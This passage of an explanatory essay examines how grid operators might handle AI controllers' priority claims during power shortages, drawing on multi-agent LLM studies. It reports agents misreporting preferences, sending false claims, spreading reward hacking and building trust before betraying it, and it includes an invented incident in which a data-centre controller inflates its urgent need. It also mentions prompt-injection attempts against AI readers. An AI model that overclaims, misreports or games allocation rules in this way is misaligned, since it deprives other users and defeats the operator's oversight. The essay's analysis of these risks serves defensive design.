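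The low bids did not change how the two agents shared the capacity, so nobody went short. But the operator can no longer infer from a low price that users place little value on capacity. The arrangement is also fragile, because if one agent bids 0.1, the other can bid 0.35, take 78% of the capacity and keep about 1.2. That would be useful if the second agent had an emergency, but it could do the same without one.

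In a related game about production quantities, cooperation weakened towards the last round, when the agents had little left to gain from future cooperation. Users who expect only one severe shortage in twenty years are in much the same position. When agents in larger groups saw only total production and not each other's choices, they acted erratically and did not reach the cooperative result. A controller on a real grid may also see only a price or a total.

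### Lies that depend on the rule

In these games, agents made requests or bids without describing their need, so the games didn't test whether agents would describe it honestly. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) gave each agent a set of true preferences and recorded whether it reported them. Five agents ranked five places, such as jobs or schools, and a fixed rule assigned each agent one place. They ran each condition 100 times with GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

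The rules differ in whether an agent can gain by submitting a false ranking. Suppose pumping stations A, B and C want hour-long power slots at 1, 2 and 3 o'clock. A and C both want 1 o'clock most, and B wants 2 o'clock most. A has priority at 1, and C has priority over B at 2.

Under the "Boston" rule, the operator fills slots from users' first choices and never reopens them. If C honestly lists 1 o'clock first and 2 o'clock second, A gets 1 o'clock, B gets 2 o'clock, and C is left with 3 o'clock. If C falsely lists 2 o'clock first, it gets that slot. Under deferred acceptance, all assignments stay provisional until the end. C can try for 1 o'clock, lose it to A, and then displace B at 2 o'clock, so it doesn't need to lie.

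Agents often misreported their preferences under the Boston rule, and this frequently won them better places. Under deferred acceptance, they told the truth 95% of the time in the conditions that Hoshino and colleagues compared with an earlier experiment, in which people told the truth about 55% of the time. When agents picked in random order, which also makes lying useless, 99% to 100% were truthful. In earlier studies of that rule, 40% to 60% of people were truthful, though their instructions were different.

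Agents did not always report honestly, even when lying could not help them. Under top trading cycles, a rule in which users in effect swap their priorities, agents using Gemini were typically truthful only 70% to 90% of the time. Under a modified form of deferred acceptance that sometimes rewards lies, agents told the truth 87% of the time, but their lies often left them worse off. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether those agents had misunderstood the rule or tried too hard to outwit it. Wording also had a small effect, with agents 3.8 percentage points less truthful when the same problem was about jobs instead of high schools.

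For an operator, these results favour rules that are easy to follow and give users no advantage from lying. However, the results cover only rankings, which don't show how much harm a user would suffer without its first choice. The agents also knew everyone's preferences, which makes advantageous lies easier to find than they would be on a real network.

### False statements when stock runs low

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines dishonesty in a less structured setting. AI agents, usually four at a time, ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year and could email one another. The study covers 20 simulations, 13 models and 2,583 emails. Nobody told the agents to deceive or to be honest.

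Another AI model classified the emails, and code compared their factual claims with the simulator's records. An email counted as misaligned if it contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices. By this definition, 12.6% of emails were misaligned, and about 65% of those contained false factual claims.

In the main analysis, the odds of sending such an email were 1.58 times as high when an agent's stock was in the lowest quarter for its simulation. Li and colleagues repeated the classification with judge models from two other companies. When they counted only emails that all three judges had flagged, the ratio fell to 1.10, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 1.70, so the data no longer showed a clear effect. The effect remained when they counted emails flagged by at least two of the three judges.

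Odds ratios can make an effect seem larger than it is. If an agent with normal stock sent misaligned emails 12% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to about 18%, and a ratio of 1.10 to about 13%. Falling revenue had no clear effect. The evidence that scarcity makes agents less honest is suggestive at best.

Many of the false statements may have been mistakes. Li and colleagues had summaries of the agents' reasoning for 218 of the misaligned emails, and only 33 summaries confirmed a bad intention. The main judge found no confirmed bad intention among the false factual claims. But the summaries may omit some intentions. The agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their bank records, and in 73% of cases the agent had looked at those records within the past simulated day. When an AI controller makes a false claim, the remedy may therefore be to fix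 how it uses its data.

The agents also sent these emails to rival businesses, not to an operator that allots capacity. An agent short of stock may try to buy some from a competitor, which is similar to making a priority claim, but the study does not establish that agents made false statements for this reason.

### How dishonesty spreads

The strongest association Li and colleagues found was between receiving misaligned emails and sending misaligned replies. The odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high when at least one of the correspondent's last five emails was misaligned. This result held up better than the one for low stock, including when the study compared each agent only with itself. However, the simulations did not assign misaligned emails at random, so the result does not establish that they caused the misaligned replies.

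Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that cheating spread among agents after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. If controllers behave similarly, an operator that accepts one inflated claim could encourage more, much as upgrades after each overload contributed to the race to the top at Google. Publishing every accepted claim would help outsiders find false ones, but it would also show other controllers which exaggerations worked.

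### Capacity that agents leave unused

A controller can also fail by relying on outdated information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested 16 agents that each had four rounds to complete one job. Server B could process two jobs per round. Server A was down for the first two rounds, then could process six jobs per round. The status report lagged by two rounds, so it still listed A as down in rounds three and four.

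The tests used five recent models at various stages: GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In one test, Luna and Haiku agents chose where to send their next request after seeing only the report and their own failures at B. Without an explanation of how A might recover, they never tried A in 1,152 decisions.

Adding 69 words that described a possible recovery helped, but only with some report formats. When the report gave each server its own observation time and labelled its figures as delayed, 99% of Haiku agents and 58% of Luna agents tried A. With a more compact report containing the same capacities, about 1% did. A grid operator could apply this with little effort by showing when it last measured each line's capacity and stating that a line may have recovered since.

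Once agents knew that A was working, they crowded onto it. Ezaki and colleagues created a final round with nine remaining jobs, room for six at A and room for two at B, and showed every agent a record of a successful request to A. If $m$ agents choose A and $b$ choose B, the number of completed jobs is

$$\min(m,6)+\min(b,2).$$

Sending seven requests to server A and two to the smaller server B would complete eight jobs. Luna, Haiku, Sol and Opus agents sent nearly every request to A, leaving B idle, and completed about six. Gemini agents overused B, sending it 147 of 216 requests, and completed 4.9 jobs on average.

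Each agent's choice was reasonable on its own, because A was working and had more room. The agents had identical information and could not see one another's choices, so they tended to choose alike. If each had independently chosen A 74% of the time, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average. Telling Luna and Haiku agents that nine jobs remained did not solve the problem.

Giving each agent a different random number, without telling it how to use the number, helped two of the models. Sol's average rose from 6.0 to 7.4 jobs and Gemini's from 4.9 to 7.4. In a separate test of Sol, agents with numbers below 0.7 never chose B, while agents with higher numbers chose it two thirds of the time. Luna and Haiku agents hardly changed their behaviour, and Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number.

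Ezaki and colleagues then checked that the differences between the numbers mattered by arranging the same set of numbers in two ways. Groups of nine Sol agents completed an average of 5.1 jobs when all nine shared a number and 7.25 when each had a different one. The overall proportion of requests to A was almost the same in both cases, so the gain came from breaking the correlation between requests within each group.

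An explicit rule worked for Haiku too. It sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and the rest to A, which raised Haiku's and Sol's averages to about 7.5. The threshold is close to 2/9, the share of jobs that B could take, so whoever sets it must know the capacities and the number of jobs. Phones on a crowded mobile network already use random draws in a similar way.

Crowding onto one option does not always waste capacity. The agents lost nothing by all choosing A when six jobs were left instead of nine, or when they had one more round. In an emergency, though, demand is high and agents may not get another chance to use the capacity they missed.

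### Deposits for the operator's attention

An operator may receive far more claims than it can examine. *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues, 2026) simulated up to 16,000 agents that could read only some of their messages. A sender could attach a deposit to have its message read first. The sender got the deposit back if the recipient read and answered the message, and lost it otherwise.

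In a simulation by Sreedhar and colleagues, one agent had to find ten partners among the 24 agents that shared its interest, while unwanted messages flooded every inbox. Agents that read messages in order of arrival found none of the relevant requests, because the researchers had set the volume of unwanted messages high enough to ensure this. When agents read messages with deposits first, a good search method found about 60% of the 24, whether the population was 1,000 or 16,000. Agents with identical inputs shared one model output, so the run with 16,000 agents did not include 16,000 independent decisions.

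A deposit shows willingness to pay rather than need, so the deposit rule's advantage depended on unwanted senders not paying. When an attacker matched the deposit, requests were simply read in order of arrival. When it paid double, no genuine requests were read.

Under these terms, an agent that makes a false priority claim gets its deposit back as long as the operator answers, even with a refusal. To discourage exaggeration, the operator would have to keep the deposit when a claim proved false, so it would again need a way to check claims.

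Claims that pass through several agents are especially easy to lose. Sreedhar and colleagues had half the agents in a network of 1,005 read messages with deposits first. Agents then found 42% as many partners through direct requests as when all of them did this, but only 5% as many through forwarded requests. A request gets through four agents only one time in sixteen if each has a one-in-two chance of reading it. A pumping station's emergency claim should therefore go straight to the operator instead of through several software agents.

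The study also found that agents broke their promises. In a scheduling test, the model offered a time it had already promised to someone else in 60% to 69% of cases, even though it could see all its earlier replies. A short list of its promises cut the rate to 28% when the model had 20 invitations. A controller could make a similar error by offering the same spare megawatt to two neighbours.

### The distance to a real emergency

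These simulations differ greatly from a grid or water emergency. The agents chose whether to make requests, submitted bids, ranked options or wrote messages, and nobody lost power or water when they chose badly. The agents in Mori and Johnson's games all wanted the same thing equally, so an operator would have had no equivalent of an ambulance to put ahead of a parked car. Ezaki and colleagues came closer by including a deadline and an outdated report, but every job mattered equally. None of the experiments had an operator choose among claims from agents with different levels of criticality during a shortage.

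A simulated water network would be a good place to do that. Suppose 20 pumping stations share a power line that can supply only 12 of them at once. An AI agent at each station reads its tank level and the weather forecast, then tells the operator how much power it needs and how much harm an outage would do. Researchers can calculate the actual harm by rerunning the simulation with that station switched off for one, two or four hours.

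They could then compare free claims with a common cap, random checks and credits. Some owners would tell their agents to keep the tank full, and others to report accurately. Some groups would use one model and others a mixture. The comparison should include ordinary software that passes on sensor readings, since an AI agent that does worse than that software should not be given the job. Ezaki and colleagues propose a related test, in which an AI coordinator and a simple scheduler receive the same information and assign the jobs.

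The researchers would need to measure overclaiming, total requests, unused capacity and harm separately, because twenty honest agents could still overload the line, while a few dishonest ones might do little damage under a good cap. They would need about 430 independent claims per condition to distinguish a 5% rate of false claims from a 10% rate with the usual statistical standards. Agents in the same simulation influence one another, so the safest approach is to run at least that many simulations per condition and compare one randomly chosen claim from each.

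A utility could follow this with a trial on live data, in which agents send claims that the operator records but does not act on. Engineers could later compare each claim with what the station actually needed. The trial would reveal mistakes without endangering anyone's supply, but it would be a weaker test of deliberate exaggeration, because a false claim could not get the station more power.

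## Should an AI controller declare its own criticality?

Operators will have to decide how far to rely on AI controllers' claims before anyone has run such trials. The simplest arrangement is for the operator to rank users by their controllers' self-declarations. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The controller has better data on its own site than anyone else.
2. During an emergency, those data change within minutes.
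3. People cannot review claims that quickly.
4. Therefore, the operator should let the controller declare its own criticality.

A pumping station's controller has the best data on the station's tank, pumps and batteries. But criticality also depends on things outside the site, such as whether the hospital it supplies has a second water main. Ranking the station means comparing it with other users, and the controller may have no data on the other stations that need the same power.

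Conditions can also change as fast as the argument assumes. In Texas, pumping stations that could cope with 30-minute outages needed an exemption once the outages stopped rotating. Other relevant facts, such as the number of people a station serves, change slowly enough to keep in a register. Rapid change is a good reason to send the operator fresh measurements, but not to let the controller use them to rank itself.

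The premise about human review is the easiest to defend. If 300 controllers update their claims every five minutes, the operator receives 3,600 claims an hour. A person who spends two minutes on each can review 30 an hour, so the operator would need 120 reviewers. Tired reviewers also miss more errors. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes how repeated requests for approval wear people down until they approve by reflex. It suggests planting known errors among the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch.

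But the operator's software can process measurements as fast as controllers send them, while people review the ranking rule beforehand and a sample of claims afterwards. The premises of the argument for self-declaration are largely true, but they support fast automatic reporting instead.

### The case against self-declaration

An AI controller serves its owner and may overclaim even if the owner never asks it to. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide written with five other cyber security agencies, gives the example of an agent that has to maximise uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. A pumping controller with a similar goal might call every need critical. This objection is sound, but it also applies to people, since California's managers filled in the forms for their own businesses. AI agents mostly told the truth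 in tests where lying could not help them, so the allocation rule may matter more than whether the claimant is human.

Similar models may also make the same mistake, as ordinary programs with a shared default setting can. One fault could then send the operator 100 false alarms at once. Reid and colleagues expect organisations to rely on the same commercial models, and warn that many agents can reach the same decision by responding to a common signal. A storm warning would be such a signal.

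AI also makes convincing evidence easier to produce. An employee might need an afternoon to write a detailed but false justification, whereas an AI controller could attach one to every claim. This is a serious problem if the operator uses another AI to read the claims. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. Text can also contain instructions meant to take over the AI that reads it, and Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 such attempts in 72 hours on a social platform for AI agents. An operator can avoid much of this by accepting only numbers in fixed fields, though a controller can still send a false number.

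A final objection is that nobody can punish an AI for a false claim. An operator can partly meet this objection by accepting messages only from controllers linked to an owner, because the company that runs an AI can be fined.

### Reporting facts instead of a rank

An operator can use what a controller reports without accepting the rank it claims. The controller sends measurable facts, and the operator calculates the rank from them by a rule it has already published.

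| Fact | Source | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Water left in the tank | Level sensor | Compare with flow in and out |
| Minutes of backup power | Battery or fuel gauge | Compare with how long it lasts in use |
| People served | Register | Inspect billing records before a shortage |
| Power in use | Electricity meter | Read the meter directly |

For a pumping station, the operator could estimate how many minutes remain before the taps run dry:

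$$t = b + \frac{60\,V}{D}.$$

Here $b$ is the minutes of backup power, $V$ is the usable water in the tank in cubic metres, and $D$ is the town's hourly use. The formula assumes that the pumps keep the tank level steady until the backup runs out. A station with 20 minutes of backup and 600 cubic metres of water, serving a town that uses 900 cubic metres an hour, has 60 minutes left.

A simple rule would divide the number of people served by the minutes remaining. If the station serves 40,000 people and has 60 minutes left, it scores about 667. A station that serves 60,000 people but has 180 minutes left scores about 333, so the smaller station gets power first. California's risk index also used a formula, but its inputs were applicants' own predictions of injuries and deaths.

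Someone still has to decide how an hour without water compares with an hour without a phone signal. If the operator publishes a rule for this, people who would lose by it can object before the shortage. But publishing the rule also lets controllers learn the thresholds, which is why Reid and colleagues say that the triggers for automatic limits on a shared resource must be hidden from participants. An operator could publish how it ranks users but keep secret which claims it will check.

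The example rule also rewards poor preparation. If the first station's owner installs an extra hour of backup, the station's score halves and it loses its lead. The operator could instead assume the same amount of backup at every station, so that buying more would not lower a station's rank. But a station whose battery had failed would then rank too low, and the households it serves would suffer.

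Some of these facts are also sensitive. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide to using AI in systems that control physical equipment, warns that pressure and flow data can reveal an organisation's activities. A list of hospitals with ten minutes of backup would help an attacker choose a target. Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic methods for certifying a claim without revealing the details. A hospital might use one to show that it had less than 30 minutes of backup without giving the exact figure, but the proof would be only as accurate as the gauge measuring the backup.

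Some researchers object to fixed rules altogether. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures*, argue that agents should adjust their goals and negotiate, because conditions shift unpredictably and different companies design their agents separately. In one example, they change an agent's goal from $J_i$ to

$$J_i - \alpha H_i,$$

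where $H_i$ measures how much it hoards and $\alpha$ sets the penalty. If a spare megawatt is worth 3 points to a data centre and hoarding it costs 4, the data centre does better to release it.

However, the operator can't measure hoarding without knowing how much the data centre needs, which is what it was trying to find out. The paper also accepts that the agents' protocols may never settle, and ERCOT's staff had only nine minutes to prevent a possible blackout. Negotiation seems better suited to sharing the capacity left after urgent needs are met.

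### What if the facts are false?

A controller can falsify measurements too. *Internet 3.0* (2025) proposes ranking AI agents by records of their performance and calls strategic misreporting the most serious threat to those records. Agents could inflate successes, hide failures, invent activity or return under a new identity after a penalty. A pumping controller could similarly report a full tank as nearly empty.

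But a false measurement has to agree with other measurements to go unnoticed. Suppose a tank has a surface area of 400 square metres, and its controller reports that the level fell by 1.5 metres in an hour, a loss of 600 cubic metres. If flow meters show that 900 cubic metres left the tank in that hour and 800 entered, the level should have fallen by only 25 centimetres. The operator can't tell from this whether the report is false, the sensor is broken or the tank is leaking, but it has a good reason to send someone to look.

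The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that several independent monitoring systems compare agents' reports with system logs. For critical sites, the operator should own at least one meter, because a site owner who controls them all could make false readings consistent.

*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) distinguishes agents that lie because they want a particular outcome from agents that lack the correct information or would have to work to get it. It studies the first kind, which can lie freely but may be caught and punished. A pumping company could give false reports for either reason, and a fine won't fix a broken level sensor unless it leads the company to repair the sensor.

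Checks made after a shortage also can't help people who have already gone without water. They can protect users in the next shortage if the controller's owner expects to still be operating then and cares about the penalty.

### An invented incident

In a hypothetical incident, a fault on a hot evening leaves an operator with 60 MW to share among a water company's pumps, a group of mobile phone sites and a data centre. Their urgent needs add up to 45 MW, so the operator could meet them all. But each controller labels its whole request critical, and the operator shares the power in proportion to the requests.

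| | Pumps (MW) | Mobile sites (MW) | Data centre (MW) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Request | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Urgent need | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Proportional share | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Share under the uniform rule | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With proportional shares, the pumps are 2 MW short of their urgent need and the mobile sites are 3 MW short, while the data centre has 20 MW more than it urgently needs. The uniform rule gives everyone 20 MW, which covers all three urgent needs even though the operator doesn't know what they are. This is partly luck, because the pumps' urgent need equals the cap.

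Twenty minutes later, a water main bursts and the pumps urgently need 28 MW to keep a hospital supplied. Under the uniform rule, they still get only 20 MW. Urgent needs now total 53 MW, so the operator could meet them if it knew which users had them.

The operator therefore relies on verified facts instead. It already has a register of essential services, and the pumping controller sends the tank level and the flow through the damaged main. The operator's software calculates the urgent needs and covers them first, allocating 28 MW to the pumps, 15 MW to the mobile sites and 10 MW to the data centre. It then shares the remaining 7 MW by the uniform rule, which brings the totals to 30, 17.5 and 12.5 MW.

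The data centre's controller, which its owner has tuned to keep as many servers running as possible, then reports an urgent need of 25 MW instead of 10 MW. The reported urgent needs now add up to 68 MW, and the operator's rule cuts them all by the same proportion. The pumps get 24.7 MW, the mobile sites 13.2 MW and the data centre 22.1 MW. The pumps are 3.3 MW short of their urgent need and the mobile sites 1.8 MW short, because the data centre gets power it does not urgently need.

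A smaller lie would have been harder to notice. If the controller had reported 17 MW, the urgent claims would have added up to exactly 60 MW. The data centre would have gained 4.5 MW, and everyone's urgent needs would still have been met.

The next day, the operator checks the claim. The data centre runs its registered essential service, software for emergency calls, in a separately metered hall. That hall used 10 MW all evening, and the other 12.1 MW went to servers training an AI model.

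The lie got the data centre about 9.6 MW more than an honest report would have. Over three hours, that is about 28.7 megawatt-hours, worth $28,700 if the company values each one at $1,000. The data centre can't return electricity it has already used, so the fine has to cancel the gain as well as deter the next lie. If the operator checks one claim in four, the fine has to be at least four times the gain, or about $115,000. If the operator checks every claim, $28,700 is enough to remove the profit, though neither fine would compensate for a hospital being left without water.

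The operator could also read the hall's meter during the shortage, so the data centre wouldn't have to report the figure. The company might respond by moving ordinary work into the essential hall, much as the Lincoln paper mill bought extra power to raise its baseline. The operator would then have to compare the reading with the hall's usual 10 MW and ask about any increase.

### Official guidance

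In their voluntary guide, CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in systems that control physical equipment. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Deciding whether a hospital's water supply should take priority over a phone network does not fit that description. Sending a tank reading comes closer, although a false reading can still do harm.

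The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic keys, listing it in a trusted registry and refusing access to unlisted agents. This also helps stop a company from registering a second controller to get two caps under the uniform rule, as long as the registry shows who owns each controller. But a registered controller with a valid key can still report the wrong tank level.

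The same guide says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. It also advises against high-impact actions without prior approval. People could follow this advice in an emergency that lasts minutes by approving the rule and its limits in advance. In the invented incident, for example, the software could act on pumping needs of up to 28 MW and refer anything higher to the duty engineer. The engineer would then see a few exceptional cases instead of thousands of routine updates.

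CISA recommends logging an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. When several organisations are involved, Reid and colleagues propose a shared log that reveals tampering, in which each organisation signs its own agents' records. A signature makes it hard for the company to deny later that it sent the report, though it does not prove that the record is true. The Australian Signals Directorate says agents should have no write access to logs, which would prevent a controller from deleting a claim after the shortage.

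Both guides recommend a safe default when something goes wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate wants agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, while CISA wants AI-controlled processes to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control. At a pumping station, the AI can stop making claims as long as the pumps keep running.

CISA does not say what should happen if the controller loses contact with the operator that allots its power. If the operator keeps honouring the last claim, a controller can keep its priority by going silent. If the operator cancels the claim, a storm that damages the phone line could also cut off the water. A minimum allotment agreed beforehand is a reasonable compromise. In the incident, the pumps could fall back to 20 MW, which would leave them 8 MW short until someone phoned. The controller and the operator would have to use the same figure,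 or the pumps might draw power that the operator had already given to someone else.

Manual control may not last through a long emergency. In a survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). The figure is from *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, in which the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues for more attention to resilience. Load shedding in Texas in 2021 lasted longer than that, nearly three days.

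### Who answers for a false claim

The site's owner should normally be responsible to the operator for every message sent with its controller's key, because the owner chose the software, benefits from the extra power and can switch the controller off. If a vendor's default setting caused an error, the owner could recover its losses from the vendor under their contract. The operator would still be responsible for a bad ranking rule, such as one that counted a hospital twice.

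This arrangement gives people affected by a false claim one company to pursue, but it may be harsh on a small water company that could not have found the fault. An operator could require repayment whenever a claim was false, and reserve larger penalties for owners that lied or ignored warnings. It could also waive penalties for errors that owners corrected promptly, since a heavy fine for every mistake would encourage owners to claim less than they need.

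Controllers can claim too much capacity between them even when no single claim looks unreasonable. If fifty controllers each rounded a 1 MW need up by 4%, they would together claim an extra 2 MW. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and say that it can be attributed only to the participating agents together. Fining one owner would make little sense, but the operator could change the rounding rule for everyone.

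A record of honesty is useful evidence, but it cannot replace checks. Reid and colleagues describe a strategy in which an agent builds trust and then betrays it when the stakes are highest. A controller that has been honest in a dozen mild shortages may never have had much to gain from lying. An operator should therefore be careful about relaxing checks for trusted users in a severe shortage.

### When the need has passed

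Suppose workers repair the main two hours after it burst, and the pumps' urgent need falls from 28 MW back to 20 MW. If the controller doesn't report this, the operator will keep 8 MW reserved for an emergency that is over. Each hour of delay withholds 8 megawatt-hours from the other users.

The operator can limit the loss by making claims expire unless the controller renews them with fresh measurements. With a 15-minute limit, a forgotten claim would tie up at most 2 megawatt-hours. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends that an agent's access rights end as soon as it finishes the task. A shorter limit would waste less power but make a brief loss of contact more dangerous.

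Expiry doesn't help if the controller keeps renewing a claim that is no longer true. The controller's owner may be reluctant to give up priority, especially if getting it back would mean waiting behind other users, so the operator should restore priority quickly when the measurements justify it. The operator should also allow some margin around the threshold, because a tank level hovering near it could otherwise switch the pumps' priority on and off every few minutes.

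When the operator calculates the rank, the controller should report improvements as promptly as new dangers. Each measurement should include the time the sensor took it, as the capacity reports did in one of the tests by Ezaki and colleagues. The operator can then compare when the tank began to refill with when the controller first reported it.
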